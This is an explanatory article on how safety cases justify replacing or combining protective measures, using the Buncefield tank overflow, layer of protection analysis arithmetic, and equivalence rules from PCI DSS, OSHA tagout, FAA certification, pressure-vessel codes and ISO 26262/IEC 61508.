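# Combining safety layers: when one protective measure can be credited as equivalent to another

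## Safety layers, credit and equivalence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators ask for safety cases in industries where a single accident can kill many people, such as fuel storage and nuclear power, and developers of advanced AI models have begun to write them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also ties the argument to a given environment, so a case made for one site does not automatically hold at another.

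Most safety cases rely on several protective measures at once, and the set of measures changes over time. A device breaks down, or an old installation has no room for the measure the regulator prefers. The operator then has to defend an equivalence claim, which is the claim that replacing one measure or set of measures with another leaves the risk no higher.

### A tank that can overflow

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, held 6 million litres of petrol and had several defences against an overflow. A gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, signalled the supervisor to act. Above them, a separate high-level switch was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm. A retaining wall around the tank, called a bund, was meant to hold any petrol that escaped, with drains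 and catchment areas beyond it.

A layer is a device, procedure, person or software safeguard that can stop or limit a harmful sequence of events. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, after the Buncefield accident, says a layer should include the means to detect the danger, work out what to do and do it in time. An alarm on its own is therefore only part of a layer, which also includes the supervisor who hears it and the valve the supervisor closes.

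A scenario pairs one initiating cause with one harmful outcome, and the stack is the set of all layers between the two. One tank has many scenarios. The gauge may stick, or someone may route a delivery to the wrong tank; the petrol may form a vapour cloud and explode, or soak into the ground. The stack differs from one scenario to the next. As the Health and Safety Executive points out, a bund does nothing to prevent a vapour cloud but may keep petrol out of the environment, so it belongs in the stack for pollution but not the one for an explosion.

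Defence in depth means relying on several successive layers so that no single failure leads to harm. Some layers prevent the event and others mitigate it, which in IEC 61511-1, the international standard for process plants, means reducing its consequences (IEC, 2003).

Tank 912 at Buncefield overflowed on 11 December 2005 despite having defence in depth. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major-hazard sites, the gauge stuck at 03:05 while the tank was still filling. All three alarms took their reading from that gauge, so none of them sounded. The high-level switch also failed, because the contractor who installed it had left off the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position, apparently thinking the padlock was only there to deter tampering. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after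 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days. The bunds leaked, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

### Credit and the multiplication rule

A demand is an occasion when a layer is needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the layer does not work on such an occasion. For a detector, this is usually called the miss rate. Only dangerous failures count, so a switch that stops a delivery for no reason is a nuisance but does not raise the PFD.

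The measure suits layers that act only after something else has gone wrong. The IEC distinguishes this "demand mode" from "continuous mode", in which a dangerous failure of the safety function leads to the hazard without any further failure. A high-level switch on a tank works in demand mode, because its failure does no harm until somebody overfills the tank. In continuous mode, the relevant figure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. The IEC notes that the continuous-mode criteria are normally right for a layer that faces demands more than once a year.

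Credit is the risk reduction that may be claimed for a layer in a safety case. It can be smaller than the amount of equipment suggests. For example, according to the US Department of Energy's *FAQs for DOE-STD-1195-2011* (2015), which explain the department's standard for instrumented safety systems, the ordinary process control system can be credited as only one layer, however many safety loops are involved.

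To combine the credits, process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk assessment that, in its basic form, works with figures rounded to the nearest power of ten. Suppose that someone routes a delivery to the wrong tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The supervisor, prompted by the gauge alarm, fails to stop the flow on one such occasion in ten, a PFD of 0.1. The high-level switch fails on one occasion in a hundred, a PFD of 0.01. The supervisor's failures leave 0.01 cases a year for the switch to deal with, and the switch lets through one in a hundred of those:

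0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The tank overflows from this cause once in ten thousand years on average. The full formula in the Health and Safety Executive's guidance includes two more kinds of factor. One is the probability that circumstances allow the cause to do damage, for example that the tank is being filled at the time. The other is the probability that an overflow leads to the harm in question, for example that the vapour ignites. The calculation above sets both to 1, so every overflow counts as harm. The analyst repeats the calculation for every cause, adds up the results and compares the total with a target.

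The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure leaves the chance of another's failure unchanged. In the example, the switch has to be just as reliable on the deliveries that the supervisor misses as it is on deliveries in general. Without that assumption, the joint failure probability, which is the chance that both layers fail on the same demand, follows the general rule

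P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

and the second factor may be far larger than the PFD measured for B alone. The IEC defines a dependent failure in just these terms, as one whose probability is not the simple product of the separate probabilities.

In this example, assuming that the two layers fail independently can understate the risk by up to a factor of ten. The layers cannot fail together more often than the better of them fails by itself, so their joint failure probability is at most 0.01. If the supervisor fails every time the switch does, harm occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, compared with 0.0001 from multiplication, and the supervisor does not reduce the risk at all. This difference can affect whether the risk is considered tolerable. In the Health and Safety Executive's risk matrix for explosions after a tank overflow, the highest band runs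 from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten thousand a year, and risks in it are tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. The multiplied figure is at the upper limit of that band, while 0.001 is above it.

Most of the difficulty in judging equivalence claims comes from this one condition. After Buncefield, British regulators asked fuel storage companies to submit LOPA studies of their tanks. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, list the recurring problems that the reviewers found, including inconsistent treatment of dependence between causes and layers. In one of their examples, the gauge alarm and a supposedly independent alarm both lead to the closing of the same valve, so a fault in that valve disables both. In another, both alarms rely on the same operator, and the analyst has to ask whether that person could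 handle both reliably under all reasonably foreseeable conditions. Analysts need to correct the arithmetic for these shared causes of failure, known as common-cause failures.

A layer can also depend on the initiating cause. The Health and Safety Executive does not allow credit for a tank gauge's alarm in a scenario that begins with that gauge failing. The table shows the example with this rule applied and a second cause added at the same illustrative frequency.

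| Cause | Times a year | PFD of supervisor with gauge alarm | PFD of high-level switch | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery sent to the wrong tank | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gauge sticks during filling | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Both causes together | | | | 0.0011 |

About nine tenths of the risk now comes from the sticking gauge, even though the two causes are equally frequent and the equipment is the same. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck much more often than the one in the table. It stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, although a stuck gauge is only dangerous while the tank is filling.

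### When operators claim equivalence

In the most familiar situation, an operator permanently replaces one measure with another. Tank 912 is an example of how this can go wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, records that the tank originally had a high-level switch of a "non-checkable" type. The switch that the site installed on 1 July 2004 allowed staff to test part of its function, but its test lever also introduced a new way for the switch to fail. Somebody had to secure the lever after every test, and nobody on the site knew that. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the site should have formally reviewed the benefits and disadvantages of the replacement, including any changes it required in testing procedures.

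Operators also need temporary stand-ins while a layer is out of service. Staff at Buncefield knew by the first week of April 2004 that the existing switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use without a working switch until July. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, ran without a switch for at least nine months. Even a short outage can matter. In the example, with the supervisor as the only remaining layer, misrouted deliveries cause 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year, or 0.0025 in three months. The tank would take 25 years to accumulate that much risk with the switch working. A stand-in, perhaps a second person who measures the level by hand throughout each delivery, has to make up for most of the lost protection from the first day.

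In other cases an operator offers several weaker measures in place of one strong one. Two layers with PFDs of 0.1 each have a joint failure probability of 0.01 if they are independent, which on paper matches the high-level switch. A letter hosted by the US Department of Energy describes a contractor who combined the reliability of each instrumented safety system as designed with that of each independent layer around it to meet the performance required of the system. The Health and Safety Executive allows a similar argument at existing fuel tanks. It prefers an automatic overfill system that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. Where such a system would create more serious risks elsewhere, the operator may propose other measures but has to show that they achieve an equivalent outcome. Of the three situations, this one depends most on independence, because each extra layer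 adds another multiplication that assumes it.

### What "equivalent" can mean

In the simplest sense, a new measure is equivalent to the old one if both have the same failure rate, each taken alone. Two switches with a PFD of 0.01 are equivalent in this sense, and a manufacturer can often supply the figure. This kind of equivalence is narrow, because a bund might also fail on one demand in a hundred and still be useless as a replacement for the switch in the explosion scenario.

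People also call two measures equivalent when they perform the same function, meaning that both respond to the same condition with the same result in the same time. A person who watches the level and closes the valve by hand is equivalent to the switch in this sense, but the bund is not. This definition does not account for how often the person fails.

The remaining meaning is that the new measure has the same effect on the risk of the whole stack. Let R be the event that all the layers that stay in place fail, X the event that the old measure fails and Y the event that the new one does. For a single cause whose frequency does not change, the replacement is acceptable if

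P(R and Y) ≤ P(R and X)

When there are several causes, the analyst multiplies the joint failure probability for each cause by that cause's frequency, adds the results and compares the totals. The sum has to include any harm that the new measure itself makes possible. For instance, an automatic shutdown that prevents overflows may add a new scenario, because a valve that shuts too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline.

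A measure's failure rate and function are not enough to determine whether this inequality holds, because neither accounts for R. A new switch might have the same PFD as the old one and do the same job, but take its reading from the tank gauge. It would then tend to fail when the gauge alarm fails. Conversely, a replacement with a higher PFD can lower the risk. Suppose the old measure has a PFD of 0.01 but fails only when the supervisor, with a PFD of 0.1, has also failed. The joint failure probability is 0.01. If a replacement with a PFD of 0.05 fails independently of the supervisor, the joint failure probability is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which halves the risk.

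A safety case needs equivalence in this last sense because its conclusion is about the whole system, not any one device. The COMAH Competent Authority found that managers at Buncefield had never examined the tank gauge and the switch together. As the gauge became less reliable, the site depended more on the switch, and because the switch was often inoperable, the site also depended more on the gauge.

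## What existing rules require before one measure may replace another

The operator of Tank 912 replaced one switch with another without formally reviewing the change. Several industries have written rules on what such a review must establish. Some cover replacement, where an organisation wants to use a different measure from the one a standard prescribes. Others cover combination, where a designer wants to build one strong safety function from two weaker parts. Whoever wants the substitution must always justify it, but the rules differ in what they require as proof and who checks it.

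### Compensating controls for card data

Organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data work under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its layers guard against theft, not equipment faults, but its test for substitution is unusually detailed. A compensating control is one or more measures that an organisation uses because it cannot meet a requirement as written.

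The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) allows this option only for organisations with a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint. Lauren Holloway of the council says a common case is an old system that nobody can update. O'Connor and Bloomfield say in *All About INFI*, a council presentation, that neither customer convenience nor poor planning qualifies.

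The control has to meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. The organisation finds the intent in the objective or purpose that the council prints beside each requirement. The control also has to go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires. The council gives the example of administrators' passwords, which an organisation must encrypt when it sends them over a network. Complex passwords and a lockout after repeated wrong guesses cannot compensate for a lack of encryption, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading the password and the standard already requires both.

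Without this condition, an organisation could remove one layer and name an existing layer as its replacement. Suppose the operator of the example tank removes the high-level switch and names the supervisor, who was already there, as the replacement. The joint failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and listing the supervisor again in the safety case does not reduce it.

Existing requirements can still contribute if they apply to another area but not to the item under review, and an organisation may combine them with new measures. For a software flaw the vendor has not yet fixed, the council suggests combining three measures: separating the affected part of the internal network, letting only the devices that need the vulnerable interface reach it, and monitoring all traffic to that interface for intrusions.

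The organisation must also address any additional risk that comes from not following the requirement. Earlier wording, which SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* reproduces, required the control to be "commensurate" with that risk, which implied that a larger risk needed a stronger control. An organisation can address a risk without a control in proportion to it, so under the current text the required strength depends more on the condition that the control provide a similar level of defence.

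Version 4 of the standard makes explicit that a compensating control cannot apply retroactively. A control adopted today cannot make up for a task that was due two quarters ago and never done, because the exposure has already happened.

The organisation has to prove all this to an assessor. It fills in a worksheet that covers the constraint, the objective of the original control, the additional risk, how the new control was tested and how it will be maintained. The assessor has to evaluate the control thoroughly at every annual assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) does not approve compensating controls itself, saying that it is not on site and cannot review the whole security environment. Under its guidance on version 4, an assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it.

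The council also warns that a control's effectiveness depends on the controls around it, and that no control will work in every environment. Applying the PCI test therefore comes close to judging equivalence by the effect on the whole stack. Its weakness is that no figure determines how similar a "similar level of defence" has to be, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same control.

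An organisation without any constraint can instead use the customized approach, designing its own control to meet the stated objective of a requirement. It must then carry out a targeted risk analysis, test the control and keep evidence that it remains effective, while the assessor devises and performs separate tests. The council excludes some requirements from this approach and forbids using a compensating control to repair a customized control that falls short.

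### Tags in place of locks

*The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule for people who service machines that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. The worker first shuts off the energy with an isolating device, such as a circuit breaker or a pipe valve. The worker then either locks the device so that nobody can operate it (lockout) or attaches a tag warning others not to operate it (tagout).

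Unlike a tag, a lock physically holds the device in place. Employers who use tags must teach their staff about this limitation and that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". An employer may still use a tag on a device that could take a lock if the employer can demonstrate that the tagout programme provides safety equivalent to lockout.

To demonstrate equivalence, the employer must comply fully with the rule's tag provisions, including those on where to attach tags, how strong the fastening must be and what training people need. The employer must also add whatever else is necessary to match the lock's protection. The OSHA text gives four examples of additional measures: removing an isolating circuit element, blocking a controlling switch, opening an extra disconnecting device and removing a valve handle. Complying with the tag provisions is therefore not enough by itself, much as complying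 with other PCI requirements does not count as a compensating control.

An employer has to show that a tagout system is equivalent to a lock only when the device can take a lock, because the employer is then turning down a better measure that was available. Where a device cannot take a lock, the employer must use tagout but need not show that it matches a lock. In 2012 a correspondent asked whether the rule was missing a "not" and meant the reverse, and OSHA (2012) replied that the text was correct. To gradually reduce the number of devices that cannot take a lock, the rule also requires that equipment installed, replaced or substantially repaired after 2 January 1990 be able to take one.

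Other US workplace rules are stricter about devices that cannot take a lock. In shipyards, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires employers to use a "tags-plus" system on such devices, made up of an isolating device with a tag and at least one additional safety measure that together provide safety equivalent to a lock. For electrical work, an employer who uses a tag without a lock must add at least one further measure, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor (2016).

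The general rule does not require an employer to submit the demonstration for approval in advance, but the employer must be able to defend it during an inspection. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *Control of Hazardous Energy* (2017) describes the OSHA directive that inspectors follow when interpreting and enforcing the rule. A qualified employee other than those who use the procedure must inspect it at least once a year. Under lockout, this employee reviews responsibilities with the workers who apply the locks. Under tagout, the review must also include the people who operate the machine or work near it, because a tag only protects people who understand it.

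### Equivalent level of safety in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers in the United States need a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of a design. Under 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1), a design that does not comply with an airworthiness provision can still qualify if other factors compensate and provide an equivalent level of safety. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the agency makes this finding of equivalence when the applicant cannot show literal compliance but can show that compensating factors exist. These factors may be design changes, required equipment or limitations on the aircraft's use. A limitation removes some of the situations in which a protective layer would be necessary, rather than adding a layer.

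The applicant has to make the request and supply the data. The certification office that handles the project writes an issue paper, which records the applicant's position and the agency's. It also prepares a memorandum that, according to the FAA, has to contain:

- the background and the reason for the request
- the regulations concerned
- the design features that do not comply
- the features that compensate for them
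- an explanation of how these provide the level of safety that the regulation intended
- the office's recommendation

The accountable directorate, a separate part of the agency, must approve the memorandum before the agency issues the certificate. The agency then publishes the memorandum, which also records the features the owner must preserve to keep the aircraft airworthy. A later engineer can therefore learn that an ordinary-looking part compensates for something else. Nobody at Buncefield had comparable information about the padlock on the high-level switch.

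An applicant cannot assume that every aviation rule allows equivalent measures. The FAA's rule requiring manufacturers to evaluate the safety of their fuel tanks originally had no provision for them. The agency's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) amended the rule to add one.

For space launches, the agency requires stronger proof and is stricter about which requirements can be met by alternative means. Under the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), an applicant who wants to use an alternative approach must show "clearly and convincingly" that it is equivalent. Applicants cannot use alternatives to most of the basic safety criteria, including the limits on public risk. An operator may therefore propose another way to keep public risk below the limit, but may not argue that some other benefit makes up for exceeding it.

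Of the replacement rules, the aviation procedure has the most thorough review, with a named decision-maker and a public record. The memorandum must explain why the compensating features are sufficient, but the procedure prescribes no calculation and no analysis of whether those features could fail together with the systems around them. The quality of the finding therefore depends on the engineers who write and review it.

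### Instruments in place of a relief valve

Most pressure vessels have a relief valve, a mechanical device that opens to let out some of the contents when the pressure gets too high. Relief valves are an old and trusted layer of protection, but they do not suit every process. Sticky contents can clog them, and some vessels would need an unreasonable number of valves or would vent dangerous substances. In such cases, operators may use instruments that detect a developing problem and respond, for example by shutting off the feed.

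Henry's *Overpressure by Design* describes the US rules for protecting pressure vessels without relief devices. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first such rules in 1996 and moved them into its pressure vessel code in 2008. The vessel's user, not its manufacturer or designer, decides whether to rely on this kind of protection. The user must have an experienced team from several disciplines, including operations staff, study every cause of excess pressure. The person in charge of operating the vessel must sign the results, and local authorities may also have to approve.

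If the user relies on instruments, the study must show that the pressure does not exceed 116% of the maximum allowable working pressure in any credible scenario, after a correction for temperature. A 2005 Welding Research Council bulletin, which the code cites for guidance, treats an event as credible if it occurs more than once in 10,000 years (0.0001 a year). Henry explains in a later article that some companies apply that figure to every scenario, while others vary it with the consequences and may require 0.00001 a year for a catastrophe but accept 0.001 a year for a minor overpressure.

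The choice makes a large difference to the equipment. Suppose a blocked outlet would raise the pressure too far once in ten years, and the instruments are the only protection. Their required PFD is the tolerable frequency divided by 0.1 per year.

| Tolerable frequency | PFD the instruments need |
|---|---|
| 0.001 a year, minor overpressure | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 a year, single figure for all scenarios | 0.001 |
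| 0.00001 a year, catastrophe | 0.0001 |

Henry reports American Petroleum Institute (API) guidance that the great majority of these high-integrity systems must work on at least 99% or 99.9% of occasions, which correspond to the first two rows of the table. The third row would usually require another independent layer.

This test compares the instruments with a tolerable risk, not with the valve they replace. If a well-maintained valve had kept the frequency of overpressure at 0.000001 a year, a replacement that achieves 0.0001 would pass, even though overpressure would become a hundred times more frequent. The petroleum institute's guidance says that, with enough redundancy, designers can make the instruments at least as available as a mechanical relief device, but the basic risk test does not require this.

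Henry also warns that risk calculations alone would justify removing many usable relief valves, because many minor scenarios meet a company's risk criteria with only basic controls, and some with no safeguards at all. He therefore stresses the institute's condition that a relief device must be "impractical" before instruments may replace it. The institute also requires engineers sizing a relief device to assume that any control valve that might have helped is in manual mode or has already failed.

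The user's obligations continue after installation. The reliability calculation assumes that staff test each instrument at a certain interval, so they have to keep to that interval. If the site lacks the skills or resources to do so, the institute advises the user to consider a different design.

### Building a higher level from two lower ones

Combination rules deal with parts that a designer creates together, usually before the system enters service. In the car industry, the standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Below A is QM (quality management), for which ordinary good practice is enough. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could still prevent it. A higher level calls for more rigorous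 design, review and testing.

Suppose that an electric steering motor must never turn the wheels without a command, and that this requirement has ASIL D. Developing all of the steering software to level D is expensive. Part 9 of the standard allows the manufacturer to divide the requirement between two parts, a procedure called ASIL decomposition. One part might be the main controller, which checks its own commands, and the other a separate monitor that cuts the motor's power when it detects unwanted steering. The standard permits these divisions:

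| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
| C | B and A; C and QM |
| B | A and A; B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

The last pair in each row can save work even though it does not lower the highest level. For example, a manufacturer might develop a small, simple monitor to level D and leave the much larger controller at QM.

Each part must meet the original requirement by itself, so that harm follows only if both fail. The two parts must also be sufficiently independent. The manufacturer must analyse what could make them fail together, and either find no plausible shared causes or control any that exist with measures that suit the original level. Two copies of the same device or program are generally not enough, because they contain the same design mistakes.

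Under the standard, a level B part of a level D requirement is labelled B(D) to show the original level. The manufacturer still has to integrate the two parts and check the result to level D. Decomposition doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures. The manufacturer also has to justify the division to a functional safety assessor. For a level D requirement, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the system.

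IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, contains a more restrictive rule. The standard uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For systems that act on demand, each level covers a tenfold range of PFD, from 0.01–0.1 at SIL 1 to 0.00001–0.0001 at SIL 4. The standard also gives each element a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, which rates how well its developers have guarded against mistakes in work such as specification and design.

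If two elements each have systematic capability 2, and the safety function fails only when both contain a fault, the designer may treat the pair as having capability 3. The designer must show that the elements are sufficiently independent, using an analysis of common-cause failures. Combining elements can raise the capability by only one level, and an element may contribute to such an increase only once. A designer therefore cannot combine two of these pairs to claim capability 4.

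ISO 26262 allows designers to go further than IEC 61508 does. They may divide an ASIL D requirement into C(D) and A(D), and then divide the C(D) part into B(D) and A(D). This leaves three parts, none above level B. The two standards use different scales, so the number of steps is not directly comparable, but only IEC 61508 explicitly bans repeated gains.

### Why the gain has a ceiling

If two independent SIL 2 layers each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, simple multiplication gives a probability of 0.000025 that both fail on the same demand, which is in the SIL 4 range. However, IEC 61508 limits the systematic capability of the pair to 3, one level above that of each layer.

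One reason is that these capabilities describe how carefully people developed an element and are not probabilities. Engineers can use records to estimate how often a valve sticks, but they have no comparable rate for design mistakes that remain after a given amount of review. The standard therefore requires designers to calculate random hardware failures separately and limits by rule what they may claim about mistakes.

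Mistakes are also more likely than worn parts to affect both elements at once. Two teams may work from the same faulty specification or overlook the same operating condition. Even a small share of common failures makes the joint failure probability much higher than the product of the two separate probabilities. Suppose two elements each have a PFD of 0.01, and one tenth of each element's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and coincidental separate failures add about 0.00008. The joint failure probability is therefore about 0.0011, rather than the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent. The second element reduces the risk by a factor of about nine, which is close to the single level that the standard allows, although the standard does not derive its rule from this calculation.

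The ban on repeated gains follows from the same concern. Without it, a designer could claim any level by adding more cheap elements, even though each new element tends to share something with those already there, such as a power supply, a sensor or an assumption about how people will use the system.

ISO 26262 is cautious in another way. Two level B parts can together satisfy a level D requirement, but the manufacturer gets no credit if the pair is more reliable than level D requires. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per ten million hours at level B and fewer than one per hundred million at level D. Over 10,000 hours of driving, a part that just meets the level B target has a 0.001 chance of failing. Two such parts, if independent, would both fail with a probability of 0.000001, a hundred times lower than the 0.0001 that the level D target allows.

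A fixed ceiling, however, gives the same credit to two elements with almost nothing in common as to two that barely meet the test for independence, so designers have little incentive to separate them further. It can also give too much credit, because a pair with a serious shared weakness may not justify even one level. For this reason, both standards require an analysis of shared causes before allowing the gain.

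### The conditions the rules share

Rules from unrelated industries set the same few conditions. Process engineers apply similar conditions before they credit a measure in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and some AI developers now have comparable rules for their own safeguards.

| Condition | PCI compensating control | Tagout for lockout | Aviation finding | Instruments for relief valve | Combination of two parts |
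|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meets the intent of the requirement | Prevents unexpected start-up or release of energy | Provides the safety the regulation intended | Keeps pressure within the limit | Together fulfil the original requirement |
| Strength | Similar level of defence | Equivalent to a lock | Equivalent level of safety | Meets a tolerable frequency | Fixed gain or list of permitted pairs |
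| No double counting | Nothing already required for the same item | Additional measures beyond the tag provisions | No explicit rule in the procedure | No credit for ordinary controls when sizing relief devices | IEC 61508: each element contributes to a gain once |
| Independence | Assessor considers surrounding controls | No explicit test | No explicit test | Team identifies independent redundancies | Analysis of shared causes |
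| Proof | Organisation documents and tests | Employer demonstrates | Applicant supplies data | Team study and reliability analysis | Designer justifies |
| Review | Assessor, every year | Inspection at least yearly; OSHA enforces | Directorate, before certification | Signature of person in charge; regular tests | Functional safety assessor |

The rules in the table differ most on independence. The combination rules make it central because the whole gain comes from having two parts. The tagout and aviation rules leave it to the judgement of whoever prepares or reviews the claim, which is a gap when the claim concerns the whole stack of safety layers.

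Most of the replacement rules also require a reason for not using the original measure. A PCI organisation needs a documented constraint, an aircraft manufacturer has to be unable to show literal compliance, and a relief valve has to be impractical. The tagout clause is an exception, because the employer does not have to explain why a tag is preferable to a lock. OSHA does require a reason for hot tapping, a kind of pipeline work in which people weld onto a pipe while it is under pressure. Hot tapping is exempt from the lockout rule only if the employer demonstrates that continuous service is essential and shutdown impractical, and uses documented procedures and special equipment with proven effectiveness.

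There is a good argument for these restrictions even though they do not measure safety. Some equivalence claims will be wrong, and neither the applicant nor the reviewer can tell in advance which ones. If organisations make such claims only when they have no reasonable alternative, fewer people will depend on a mistaken claim.

### A tagout claim, step by step

Suppose a fitter has to climb into an industrial mixer to replace a blade. The mixer's electrical disconnect switch has a hole for a padlock, but the employer prefers tags because several shifts share the machine. To use tags instead, the employer has to show that the tagout programme is as safe as a lock.

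The rule contains no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. A demand is an attempt to start the mixer while the fitter is inside. A lock fails on one demand in a thousand, for instance because a colleague wrongly cuts it off. A tag fails on one demand in ten, because the person trying to start the mixer does not notice it or thinks it is out of date. The tag alone is therefore a hundred times more likely to fail than the lock.

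The employer first offers better training, clearer tags and a yearly inspection. The rule already requires these of every tagout programme, so they cannot serve as the additional measure. They are also part of why the tag fails only one time in ten, so counting them again would credit the same protection twice.

The employer then proposes a second disconnect switch on the same panel, also open and with a tag of its own. Opening an extra disconnecting device is among the examples in the rule, but that does not settle the matter, because the employer still has to demonstrate equivalence. The second measure has to satisfy

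0.1 × P(second measure fails, given that the tag has failed) ≤ 0.001

so it may fail on at most one in a hundred of the occasions when somebody has already disregarded the first tag. A person who believes that the job is finished will probably disregard both tags. If this happens half the time, the combined failure probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, fifty times that of the lock. Even if the two tags were independent, the figure would be 0.01, which is still ten times too high.

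The claim succeeds when the employer adds a different isolating step. Before climbing in, the fitter removes the fuses from the mixer's supply and carries them until the work is done. Somebody who ignores the tag and closes the switch still cannot start the mixer without opening the fuse box, noticing the gap and fetching replacements from a store elsewhere on the site. If this happens one in every 200 times the tag fails, the probability that both measures fail is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, half the lock's failure probability.

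The employer has to check a measure's purpose as well as its strength. Removing the fuses stops the motor, but a pneumatic valve could still move the blades, or a heavy blade could swing down under its own weight. The rule requires the fitter to isolate every energy source, make any stored energy safe, and verify the isolation before starting work.

The employer writes the fuse removal into the procedure and trains the operators as well as the fitters. At least once a year, an authorised employee who does not use the procedure must inspect it. That inspection should include the fuse box, because the calculation depends on how hard it is to find a replacement fuse. If somebody has started keeping spares there, the fuse removal might fail in one in ten cases where the tag has failed. The combined probability of failure would then be 0.01, ten times that of the lock, even though the tag and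 the procedure had not changed.

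## Working out the credit each measure earns

The failure probabilities for the lock, tag and missing fuse in the mixer example were illustrative, but a real equivalence claim needs defensible figures. In process plants, engineers usually get them from layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which has become much more popular since a book introduced it in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The consultancy Primatech points out that engineers can use LOPA to decide between alternative safeguards, but not to come up with them.

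### One scenario from cause to target

CEP's *LOPA*, a magazine article for chemical engineers, explains that the analyst works on one scenario at a time. Suppose a planner enters the wrong volume for a petrol delivery, so more arrives than the tank can hold. The tank overflows and the vapour explodes. The planner makes this mistake 0.2 times a year, or once in five years.

The analyst lists every safeguard that might prevent the explosion and decides which of them qualify as independent protection layers. Only these earn credit. Engineers word the criteria differently, but a safeguard generally has to be:

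- specific, meaning that it can detect this sequence of events and stop it
- independent of the initiating cause and of every other layer that earns credit
- dependable, meaning that it works often enough to be worth counting
- auditable, meaning that somebody can inspect or test it and record the result

GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies criteria like these to a high-pressure separator, a vessel that could release its pressure into weaker equipment if its liquid runs low. A controller monitors the liquid level and closes a valve when the level drops too far. An alarm for low liquid qualifies as a layer of protection against that controller failing because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own hardware, staff can inspect it routinely, and it is available at least 90% of the time.

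A safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another, as Primatech notes, so the analyst has to repeat the exercise for each scenario. For the oversized delivery, the results might look like this:

| Safeguard | Credit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge alarm and supervisor | Yes | Neither depends on the planner |
| High-level switch | Yes | Has its own sensor and valve |
| Operator's round every two hours | No | Usually comes too late |
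| Written filling procedure | No | Cannot detect an overflow or stop it |
| Staff training | No | Already part of the supervisor's reliability |
| Bund | No | Does not prevent a vapour cloud |
| Fire alarm | No | Does not stop the overflow |

The operator's round fails as a layer because it is too infrequent. If a leak can start at any moment and the operator passes every 120 minutes, the chance that nobody passes within the first 30 minutes is 90/120, or 0.75. The filling procedure also fails, because the Health and Safety Executive does not accept procedures as layers in their own right, on the grounds that a procedure cannot identify a hazard or act on it. Its effect is already included in the failure probability of whoever follows it.

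Next, the analyst assigns a probability of failure on demand (PFD) to each layer that qualifies. The figure has to cover the whole layer. If the alarm hardware fails on one demand in ten and the supervisor fails to respond to one alarm in ten, the layer works only when both do:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

This is almost twice the round figure of 0.1 in the earlier tank examples. With a PFD of 0.01 for the high-level switch, the explosion scenario has a frequency of

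0.2 per year × 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.00038 per year

if every overflow leads to an explosion. The last step is to compare this with a target. If the company tolerates 0.00001 a year for the scenario, the result is 38 times too high, and the company needs another independent layer with a PFD of about 0.026 or better.

Setting the target needs as much care as estimating the failure probabilities. One British fuel company divided its tolerable figure by ten, because people on the site also face other risks. It assigned 60% of the result to one tank, which received 60% of the imported petrol, giving that tank a target of 0.0000006 a year. If the company had applied its full figure to every tank and every hazard, each could have passed while the total was far above what it considered tolerable.

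### Counting the same protection twice

After the Buncefield explosion, British fuel storage companies had until June 2007 to complete their first LOPA studies. The regulators reviewed a sample and found fundamental errors, according to UKOPA (2008), the association of UK pipeline operators. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) describes what went wrong in fifteen of the studies, without naming the companies.

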